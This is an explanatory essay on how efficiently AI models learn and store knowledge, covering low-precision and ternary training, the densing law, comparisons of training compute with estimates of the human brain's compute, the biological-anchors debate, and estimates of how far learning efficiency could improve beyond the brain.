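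Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models and found that rounding a model to P bits after training adds a loss of about

k × (D^u / N^v) × e^(−P/w)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and k, u, v and w are fitted constants. Since u and v are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. If both were 0.5 (an invented figure), a model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter would lose ten times as much as one trained on the 20 that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that more training packs more information into each parameter, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Past some point, additional training makes the rounded model worse.

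Even if the damage is real, the explanation may be wrong. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) followed open models through training and found that the harm from rounding jumps when developers reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, near the end of a run, regardless of how much text the model has seen. On this account, Kumar and colleagues mistook an effect of their training schedule for an effect of data.

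Developers can also use low precision during training, so that the model adapts to it. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a smaller "effective" number of parameters. If only the parameters have low precision, a model with N parameters of P bits each performs like one with N(1 − e^(−P/g)) parameters, where g is another fitted constant. When the rest of the arithmetic has low precision too, each operation takes less compute but the model has to be larger. They estimate that seven or eight bits is the best compromise, and that going below four would require models more than four times as large. They tested this on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

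The largest published training runs of 2026 have gone down to about four bits per value. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that it trained a model with 550 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a four-bit format. The loss was less than 0.4% worse, on average, than when NVIDIA switched stretches of the same run to 16 bits. But NVIDIA kept several sensitive parts at higher precision throughout, including the last 16 of the 108 layers. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per value, because every 16 values share an eight-bit scale. For its own model, Inkling 2 Small, the lab used NVFP4 only in the forward pass. It used eight bits in the backward pass, which calculates the adjustments to the parameters, because small rounding biases can build up there.

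In Thinking Machines Lab's largest runs, four-bit arithmetic made pretraining only 8% faster than using eight bits throughout, even though the chips do four-bit arithmetic three times as fast as eight-bit. In any case, lower precision isn't an efficiency gain, because it speeds up each FLOP without reducing the number of FLOPs.

### Parameters with three values

Some models use far fewer than four bits per parameter. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes BitNet b1.58, a model trained so that nearly every parameter is −1, 0 or 1. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. With 700 million parameters, BitNet had a perplexity of 12.87, compared with 12.33 for a 16-bit model of the same size and training. With three billion, BitNet had a perplexity of 9.91, compared with 10.04, and scored slightly higher on a set of common tests. *BitNet b1.58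 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) reports that a later version with two billion parameters did better overall than a 1.5-billion-parameter model rounded to four bits. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists a model of this kind with 20 billion parameters.

A three-valued parameter can hold at most 1.58 bits, so a three-valued model filled with facts must store at least a fifth less than the 16-bit models of Allen-Zhu and Li, which stored two bits per parameter. The results above come from ordinary tests of perplexity and ability, which can miss this difference because they don't fill a model with rare facts. *Linger and Lose* (2026) ran the biography test on models trained at several precisions and found that three-valued models could lose more than half of their stored knowledge while loss and test scores hardly changed. Small models given as many facts as they could hold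 learned them, then lost most of them before training ended. The paper attributes this to unstable training, so a better method might recover much of the lost knowledge.

Converting an existing model's parameters to three values also harms some abilities more than others. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) converted a model with 752 million parameters but retrained it on only 72 million tokens, which may explain part of the damage.

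Today's formats leave little room to shrink models further. Going from 4.5 bits per parameter to 1.58 would shrink a model's file by a factor of 2.8, and no format can make the file smaller than the information the model has to hold.

### The densing law

Much larger savings seem to come from needing fewer parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark scores, divided by the model's actual parameter count. In the original fit to 29 open models, as described in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), density doubled about every 3.3 months. The later estimate is 3.5 months. *Densing Law of LLMs* predicts that the trend will continue "for a considerable period".

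Density can't keep doubling every 3.5 months for long on tests of facts. Five years at that rate would multiply it by about 145,000, so a model that needs eight billion parameters today would need only about 55,000. At two bits each, those parameters would hold 14 kilobytes, or about 2,300 of the invented biographies. Even if each parameter used all of its 16 bits, the total would be only 110 kilobytes.

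For many tests, the trend would have to break much sooner. Suppose a test draws on a billion bits of facts, the amount in 21 million biographies. Storing them at two bits per parameter takes 500 million parameters. The trend would shrink an eight-billion-parameter model to that size in four doublings, or 14 months.

For obscure facts, the densing law seems not to hold even now. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions whose answers can't be deduced, such as the year a little-known museum opened. If the law held, the share of these questions that models of a given size answer correctly would rise by 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 open models, the actual rise was 1.6 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Larger models did much better than smaller ones, whatever their age.

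Li's method may have hidden some progress, because it dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. If the weaker model was newer, some of those questions would have been evidence of progress. The result also doesn't show that the models had reached their storage limit. If real models store much less than two bits of useful facts per parameter, better training data could still increase the number of facts stored at a given size. Developers may have worked on other abilities instead.

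Li accepts the densing law for reasoning and following instructions, skills that developers can compress by finding better methods. This is consistent with the counting bound. A table of all sums of two ten-digit numbers would have 10²⁰ entries, but the rule for adding them fits in a few lines of code. A 1982 chess program used 672 bytes of a home computer's memory, though it played weakly. Nobody knows how few bits a good mathematician's or programmer's skills would take, so storage sets no useful limit on how small a model with only those skills could be.

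### Keeping facts elsewhere

A model can look up facts instead of storing them in its parameters. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input. The facts still take up space on a disk, but they require no computation until somebody needs them. An ordinary dense model uses every parameter to predict every token, so storing a museum's opening date adds to the computation needed to answer a question about algebra. Li cites a study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on unpopular facts that models couldn't recall.

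Retrieval works best when the question makes clear what to look for. A doctor can look up the treatment for a rare disease after recognizing it, but may first have to connect three unremarkable symptoms to recognize it. A model with very little stored knowledge would also struggle to judge which retrieved passages were relevant. So some facts have to stay in the parameters, though nobody has measured how many.

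Sparse models can store facts in their parameters while using less computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer that used under 9% of their parameters for each token. Dense models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as these models after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1.5 times as much after 100. Li likewise found that a sparse model's total number of parameters predicts its factual knowledge better than the number it uses per token.

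Nemotron 3 Ultra uses only 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 20 trillion tokens took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of what a dense model of the same total size would have needed. The counting bound still applies to all 550 billion parameters, but a developer can add storage with little extra computation by using only a fraction of the parameters for each token.

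### From storage to training compute

Filling a model with facts takes a great deal of compute with current methods. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's models, with about 250 million parameters, learned ten million biographies from roughly 800 billion tokens. That took around 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or more than two trillion for each stored bit. A dense model twice as large can hold twice as many facts, so filling it takes twice as many tokens, and each token takes twice as much compute. Total compute therefore grows with the square of capacity. At that rate, filling a trillion parameters would take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and three quadrillion tokens. That much compute is about 200 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below, so trillion-parameter models are unlikely to contain anything like 250 gigabytes of facts.

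Nearly all of this compute goes to repetition, which the storage limit doesn't require. The same run would take a thousandth of the compute if the learner could retain each fact after a single exposure. A computer can copy 250 gigabytes to a disk in about a trillion operations.

The limit sets a minimum number of parameters, which restricts one source of downward gains. At two bits per parameter, the test that draws on a billion bits requires at least 500 million parameters, so developers can shrink an eight-billion-parameter model by at most a factor of 16. Any further reduction in compute for a dense model must come from using fewer tokens. The training data must also include each fact at least once. At about 80 tokens per biography, 21 million biographies come to 1.7 billion tokens, and training a dense 500-million-parameter model on them once would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training an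 eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

The difference is about five orders of magnitude, even for a purely factual test. Part of this gap can't be closed in practice, because the smaller model would also have to learn enough English to understand the questions.

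## How much compute does a brain spend on learning?

By the usual estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. Training GPT-3 took about a third of that, and the largest training run of 2026 took nearly a thousand times as much. But the estimate for the brain could easily be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because models and people learn different things and evolution had shaped the brain before it learned anything.

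### From synapses to FLOP

The estimate starts with the brain's computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith asks how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and relied most on counting the signals between brain cells. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account, gives the arithmetic.

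The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, the cells that carry most of its signals. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to one another through between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections, called synapses. Carlsmith assumes that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so the brain's synapses together receive between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes a second.

In the simplest models, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's total, which takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real effect is more complicated. At 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second, this comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modeling when each neuron fires takes another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain.

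Learning changes the strength of synapses. Carlsmith thinks the range plausibly covers the compute for these changes too, partly because many of them are slower than spikes. Other signals in the brain, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, may be important, but most are slower or less precise than spikes, so they probably add little to the total.

The middle of the range, counted in powers of ten, is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that this is enough to match a brain's capabilities, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. In 2020, ten graphics chips at about $10,000 each could do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the estimate is right, running a program as capable as a brain is fairly cheap, but finding that program is difficult.

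A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP by that age. The full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The choice of age matters much less, since stopping at 18 would lower the middle figure only to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

This total includes everything the brain does, from controlling breathing to dreaming, and nobody knows what share of it contributes to learning. But training compute also includes the compute needed to run the model. For each training token, a model uses six FLOP per parameter, two to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

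### Other ways to reach a number

Carlsmith also compared parts of the brain with machines that do similar work. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so a machine would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate. If this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, and fully matching people would take 100 times as much compute as the network uses, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these two assumptions "very made-up".

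Estimates scaled up from the retina are less consistent. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than that, and modern neural networks that predict its output imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests a maximum for its compute. By Landauer's principle, an ideal computer that erased bits in the usual way could do about 10²¹ eight-bit FLOP/s on that power. This isn't a strict limit, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP, and a computer can in theory do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. A fourth method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Carlsmith cites two such estimates without having checked them. One is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and the other is 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷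 FLOP/s.

Most of these results overlap with the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but neuroscientists can't yet confirm that range. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low estimates. One model, a deep network that predicts when a single neuron fires, could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

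### The largest training runs

OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. For GPT-4, Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The newer GPT-6 Astra may have passed it, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP.

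The table gives the difference in compute between each training run and a billion seconds of brain activity, in orders of magnitude (OOMs). A plus sign means the training run used more.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | +1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | +3.3 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
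| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | +4.7 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | almost 10²⁷ | +5 | +3 | +1 |

Estimates of the compute used to train models are also uncertain, but usually less so. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* rates its figures as accurate to within a factor of three for the best-documented models and a factor of 30 for the most speculative. The two largest runs therefore probably used more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, even if the brain is at the top of Carlsmith's range.

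A leading model doesn't always need that much compute. According to 机器之心, some 2026 Claude models advanced the state of the art with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, although a reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude away from the middle estimate for the brain.

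These gaps measure how much compute each learner used. They would measure efficiency only if the learners ended up with the same abilities.

### Exam knowledge

On broad exams, models may already need less compute than people do. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% and gpt-oss-20b scores more than 80%. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced the exam in 2020, found that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. They estimated that experts would score about 90% if each answered only questions in their own field.

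Few people, if any, could match gpt-oss-20b across all 57 subjects, yet its training took less than a third of the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs by the age of 32. This comparison depends on the middle estimate for the brain. If the brain instead runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, it performs 10²² FLOP by that age, and training the model took 30 times as much.

The model may also have learned from other models that took a lot of compute to train. Epoch AI thinks distillation and synthetic data, which is training text written by other models, explain part of the rapid fall in training costs. If gpt-oss-20b learned from a teacher that took as much compute to train as GPT-4, the two runs together used about 20 times the lifetime figure. Synthetic data can also target the skills that exams test, so a model's scores may overstate its general ability.

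But people also learn from teachers. A student can learn calculus in a year because Newton, Leibniz and many later mathematicians worked it out first. If the model's total includes its teacher's compute, the student's should include theirs. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and at 10²⁴ FLOP each, their brains did at most 10³⁵ FLOP. Models also get much of what these people worked out from their training text, so it is hard to justify counting this compute for one kind of learner and not the other.

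The comparison depends heavily on how many subjects are learned. A person who studies each of the 57 subjects for 1,000 hours spends about 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP at the middle rate, which is close to the training compute of gpt-oss-20b. Studying only one of them takes 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, around an eightieth of the model's total. Any learner must learn to read before studying law or chemistry, but the model's advantage seems to come mainly from learning so many subjects at once.

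### Where people still learn faster

People can learn many practical skills from much less experience than machines need. A teenager may learn to drive in 50 hours, during which the brain does about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while developers of self-driving cars have collected many millions of miles of driving. But the teenager has already spent 17 years learning to see, judge distances and predict what other people will do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from about five million games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player, however, so the extra games also produced extra skill.

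Learning from fewer examples doesn't necessarily take less compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the age of 13, or 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each of the 100 million words a child has heard by then. GPT-3's training took about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per word, or 3,000 times less. The real difference is smaller, because only part of a child's brain activity involves language. Still, children may learn from so few words partly because their brains do so much computation for each one, much as ensembles of models use extra compute to learn from less data.

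### What evolution contributed

Evolution shaped the layout of a newborn's brain, its reflexes and the rules by which its synapses change, so the brain doesn't start out like a network with random parameters. The 10²⁴ figure leaves out whatever computation went into evolving these features.

Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate that computation in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The report forecast when transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, might arrive. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. This gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP since the first neurons, or around 5,000 FLOP/s per ancestor over roughly half a billion years. That rate is reasonable for a worm whose neurons have some 7,000 connections. But the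 number of ancestors can't be known accurately, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the report, gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for the same total.

If this computation counts as part of human learning, today's models are already far more efficient than people, since even Grok 4's training used 14 orders of magnitude less than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

A common reply is that evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, less than 800 megabytes. Natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of this DNA, which leaves somewhat under 10⁹ bits for the entire body. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and storing even one bit about each would take 100,000 times as many bits. Experience, chance and general rules of growth must therefore determine nearly all the details of the wiring.

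So evolution can't have given people much ready-made knowledge, but a billion bits could still give a learner a large head start. By Cover and King's estimate of 1.3 bits per character, all the speech a child hears by age 13 contains only about 7 × 10⁸ bits. The amount of information also doesn't show how hard it was to find, since even a short cipher key can take a huge amount of computation to find.

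Evolution was a very wasteful search, though, so 10⁴¹ FLOP is a poor estimate of what an engineer would need to find the same information. Most of that computation went into worms finding food, and what each worm learned was lost when it died. Another of Cotra's estimates, the genome anchor, assumes that gradient training could do the search instead, using a model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The model runs on about as much computing power as a brain and gets useful feedback only once every few years. After adjustments, this comes to about 10³³ FLOP, eight OOMs less than the estimate for evolution.

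Models also get a head start from decades of research into network designs and training methods, and their training compute doesn't include that research either.

### Is FLOP the right unit?

Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough to do what the brain does. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s isn't a measurement of anything in the brain, because neurons don't add and multiply floating-point numbers. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks would equal a steel bridge. That question has no clear answer, but an engineer could work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that did the same job.

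An estimate based on the brain's individual parts may also be far too high. Simulating a computer chip one transistor at a time takes many more operations than the chip itself performs, and Carlsmith gives this as one reason why fewer than 10¹³ FLOP/s might be enough for a brain.

FLOP counts also leave out memory and the speed at which information moves, which can matter more than the number of operations. A large brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so the program had to recreate the connections at every step.

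A brain's energy use is easier to measure than its FLOP, but comparing energy gives a much larger gap between brains and AI training runs. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours in a billion seconds. A 300-megawatt data centre with chips common in 2025 can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months if the chips run at 40% of their top speed. At that efficiency, a training run the size of Grok 4's would use about 250,000 megawatt-hours. That is about 45,000 times as much energy as the brain uses, but only 500 times as many FLOP. Energy use also depends on the hardware, so FLOP are still the better unit for comparing learning methods, even though estimates of the brain's FLOP are so uncertain.

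### The dispute over biological anchors

Cotra's report estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, using six "biological anchors" based on the brain and its history. The middle estimates ran from 10²⁸ FLOP for the anchor based on a human lifetime to 10⁴¹ for the one based on evolution. The lifetime anchor is higher than 10²⁴ because it predicts what engineers would need, and machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%. According to Epoch AI's guide, if the lifetime anchor were right, there would have been a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for playing *StarCraft II*, could produce transformative AI.

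Three anchors based on a hypothetical neural network with the brain's computing power received 65% of the weight. They range from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP, depending on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it acted. So even people who accept the brain as a guide can get answers many orders of magnitude apart.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He also expected a new kind of method to make the calculations irrelevant. No amount of effort could have produced an aeroplane in 1900, but engineers could build one by 1920, and that change is hard to describe as a steady improvement in efficiency.

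*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that no such break had occurred by 2026. Progress had come mostly from more compute and had been smooth enough to measure. Cotra's forecast of transformative AI around 2050 now looks much too late, but the retrospective attributes this mainly to underestimating yearly efficiency gains. It adds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain that plans over hours or days, would hardly have changed the forecast.

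This supports the forecast better than it supports the anchors. A large error in any one anchor matters little to a forecast that covers 12 OOMs of growth in effective compute, because rapid growth makes up an OOM within a year or two. It matters much more to an estimate of the efficiency gap between models and brains, where an error of two OOMs in the brain's compute could turn a gap of three OOMs into one or five.

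### A limit from one side

Yudkowsky's objection has less force against the weaker claim that learning as efficiently as the brain is possible. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to imitate a brain, including how it learns, then a program that started with the information in the genome could reach an adult's abilities with about 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP still does worse than people at some skill, the efficiency ceiling for that skill must be at least three OOMs above the efficiency of the method that trained the model. If imitating a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the gap would be at least one OOM, and if it takes 10²¹, the comparison wouldn't show that any gain is possible. For exam knowledge, gpt-oss-20b may already be better evidence than the brain of what is possible.

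The brain's compute doesn't tell us how much more efficient a learner could be. In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, if the only bridge in town contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need only half as many. There are reasons to expect a better design than the brain's, since neurons are noisy, many of them do overlapping work, and evolution could never start over. Carlsmith finds such reasons more convincing than the arguments that a computer would need more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but we can't use them to work out how much smaller the budget could be.

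## How far beyond the brain could learning efficiency go?

The most detailed published estimate is that learning could become between 10,000 and ten billion times as efficient as it is in the human brain. Davidson and Houlden reached this estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) by listing seven ways to improve on human learning and estimating a range for the gain from each. The largest range depends on a calculation that may not apply to brains, and most of the others are guesses. The list gives reasons to think that a machine could learn more efficiently than a brain, but no reason to think that these seven improvements are the limit.

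| Possible improvement | Efficiency gain | OOMs (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a learner of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| Less irrelevant experience | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Extending the variation between people | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
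| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |

### Is the brain too big for its data?

Davidson and Houlden count each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as a parameter and each second of experience as one data point, which gives about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a learner of that size should have 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, and collecting them at one per second would take more than 60 million years. They suggest that the brain is badly short of data because animals don't live long enough to gather more.

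Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows how much compute the data shortage would waste. For a brain-sized model with 10¹⁴ parameters trained on 10⁹ tokens, the penalty for limited size is about 0.007 and the penalty for limited data is 1.24, so the loss is about 1.25 above the floor. Training a model with about 250 million parameters on 8.4 billion tokens reaches the same loss with the least compute, 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The brain-sized model takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 47,000 times as much, or 4.7 OOMs more. Davidson and Houlden read a little over 5 OOMs off a chart and also give a figure of 4.5, which Tamay Besiroglu calculated with code. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants for the formula also give 4.7.

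So the arithmetic is correct, but its result is hard to believe. It implies that a human brain only matches the loss of a language model about a sixth the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This may be roughly right for predicting text. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on why brains and networks learn so differently, points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do. But people can do research and GPT-2 couldn't, so the loss in the formula is a poor measure of what a brain has learned.

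The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the estimate. Today's models already have enough data for their size. If they need four OOMs more compute than a brain, and the brain wastes another 4.7 OOMs by being too big for its data, then a brain of the right size would learn almost nine OOMs more efficiently than current methods. Either the brain's learning rules are extraordinarily good, or the brain isn't short of data in the way the formula implies.

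A learner that learns more from each data point needs fewer of them. Suppose a second of human experience teaches as much as 10,000 tokens, which is about the upper estimate of how much more efficiently children learn from words than models do. The formula then gives a saving of only about 37 times, or 1.6 OOMs. Counting one data point per second is arbitrary too, and every tenfold increase in the count lowers the result by roughly 0.8 OOMs. Counting all raw sensory information would give a far higher number, but *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that most of what people see and hear is predictable and teaches them little.

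In the forum discussion *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big*, one participant calls applying the rule to people "a bizarre connection" because the rule describes a trade-off within one kind of language model. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best proportions for a brain might be completely different, and their range for this item starts at a factor of ten.

Even for language models, the formula works badly when data are scarce. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models that had plenty of text and saw each token about once. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens. In the Chinchilla formula, a shortage of data adds the same amount to every model's loss, but in these experiments it added more to the loss of larger models. A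 brain-sized network might therefore gain even more from extra data than the formula predicts.

How much it hurts to make a model too big also depends on the training method. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier recipe for training on 100 million tokens reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Beyond that, the recipe's scaling law predicted that more compute would raise the loss. Part of the problem was that the recipe used the same training settings for every model size. When Baron and colleagues adjusted the settings to the size and averaged several models, the loss was 3.27 with the same compute and fell below 3.20 with ten times as much.

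*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests that people may generalize well because their brains have so many more synapses than data points. On this view, a very large network that learns in big steps from a small, varied dataset can't memorize much, so it learns rules that apply more widely. A smaller brain with more data would then lose the ability that makes people efficient. The essay offers this as a hypothesis to test, and its evidence is a long list of puzzles that the hypothesis would explain.

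An experiment could settle much of this. Xu and colleagues trained models with as few as about 0.07 tokens per parameter, whereas a brain has 0.00001 data points per synapse. A model with a trillion parameters and ten million tokens would match the brain's proportions. One pass through the text would take 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half of what Kim and colleagues' largest ensemble needed, although holding the model would take many more chips. Comparing it with smaller models trained on the same text would show whether the extra parameters are wasted.

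### Better experience

People spend little of their lives learning what their work requires. Davidson and Houlden consider an expert in machine learning, who studies for at most eight hours a day and has also spent time on poetry and history. An AI that studied around the clock would gain a factor of three, and they allow up to ten for leaving out irrelevant subjects. The upper figure could easily be higher, since ten thousand hours of relevant study is only about one twenty-eighth of a billion seconds (32 years). But some of the other hours are useful too, because a researcher also needs the language and common sense that come from ordinary life.

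They allow another factor of 3 to 300 for better data. People learn much faster from an excellent teacher than from a poor one, and AI systems could prepare even better lessons, including demonstrations of work that no human could do.

Researchers have measured part of this for language models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares ways of choosing training text, using more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Choosing documents that resembled the practice examples of standard tests reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 4.7 compared with unfiltered text, and by a factor of 2.1 compared with text already filtered by a strong existing method. Such selection both removes irrelevant text and improves quality, and the estimated combined gain for these two items is a factor of 9 to 3,000. The measured gain is below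 that range, but selection can only pick from documents that already exist.

New data could help far more on some tasks. In the ten-bit parity problem, adding intermediate results to the examples shortened the search by more than eight orders of magnitude, so 300 isn't a general limit. But someone has to know the intermediate results before they can be added, which rules this out for unsolved scientific problems. The value of better data therefore varies too much between tasks for a single range to be informative.

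It is also unclear where the data would come from. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 180 trillion tokens, and Baron and colleagues cite a forecast that training sets would match the stock of public human writing in 2026. When a reader raised this problem in the comments on Forethought's paper, Davidson agreed that the treatment of data was one of the paper's biggest weaknesses. He suggested that AI systems could build practice environments and write lessons for the skills they lack. The compute used to write those lessons would offset some of the saving, unless many models learned from the same ones.

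### Better learners

Signals travel slowly through the brain, and the layout of its tissue limits its learning rules. A brain can't share weights, or use the same parameters in several parts of a network. Each synapse changes according to what happens nearby, while gradient training adjusts every parameter according to the error in the network's final output. Davidson and Houlden guess that removing these constraints would improve learning efficiency by a factor of 3 to 100. They add that computer chips have their own constraints, such as slow memory access, and that evolution fitted the brain's hardware and learning rules to each other.

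*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) proves that weight sharing can reduce the number of examples a network needs. In the task it studies, each image is made of k patches with d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a faint pattern or its negative, the others contain only noise, and the network has to decide which version is present. A network that uses the same weights for every patch needs roughly k + d examples. A network with separate weights for each patch needs at least about k × d, because it has to learn the pattern again in every position.

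With 100 patches of 100 numbers, that is 200 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This 50-fold reduction is within Davidson and Houlden's range, but with 1,000 patches of 1,000 numbers the reduction would be 500-fold. The proof applies to gradient descent and similar methods, and a brain may learn differently. People can also avoid part of the problem by moving their eyes, which brings an object to the same part of the retina wherever it is in the scene.

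Today's models already share weights and use the error in the final output, yet by this estimate they learn several orders of magnitude less efficiently than the brain. Only a learner that combined these advantages with whatever the brain does better would get the full gain, and nobody knows whether that combination is possible. Experiments with local learning rules could help narrow the range. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, every local rule researchers have proposed for the brain does worse than ordinary gradient training or only about as well. That suggests learning locally is a disadvantage, but the brain may use a rule that nobody has found.

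Davidson and Houlden base one part of their estimate on the large differences in ability that already exist between people. They imagine combining all the favourable genetic variants and continuing in the same direction, for a gain of more than 100 IQ points. By their rough calculation, doubling the compute of a lifetime's learning corresponds to about 30 points, so 100 points correspond to a factor of ten. If a doubling corresponded to only 15 points, the factor would be 100. Modern IQ tests can't measure ability reliably that far above the average, so nobody can check whether the relationship still holds there.

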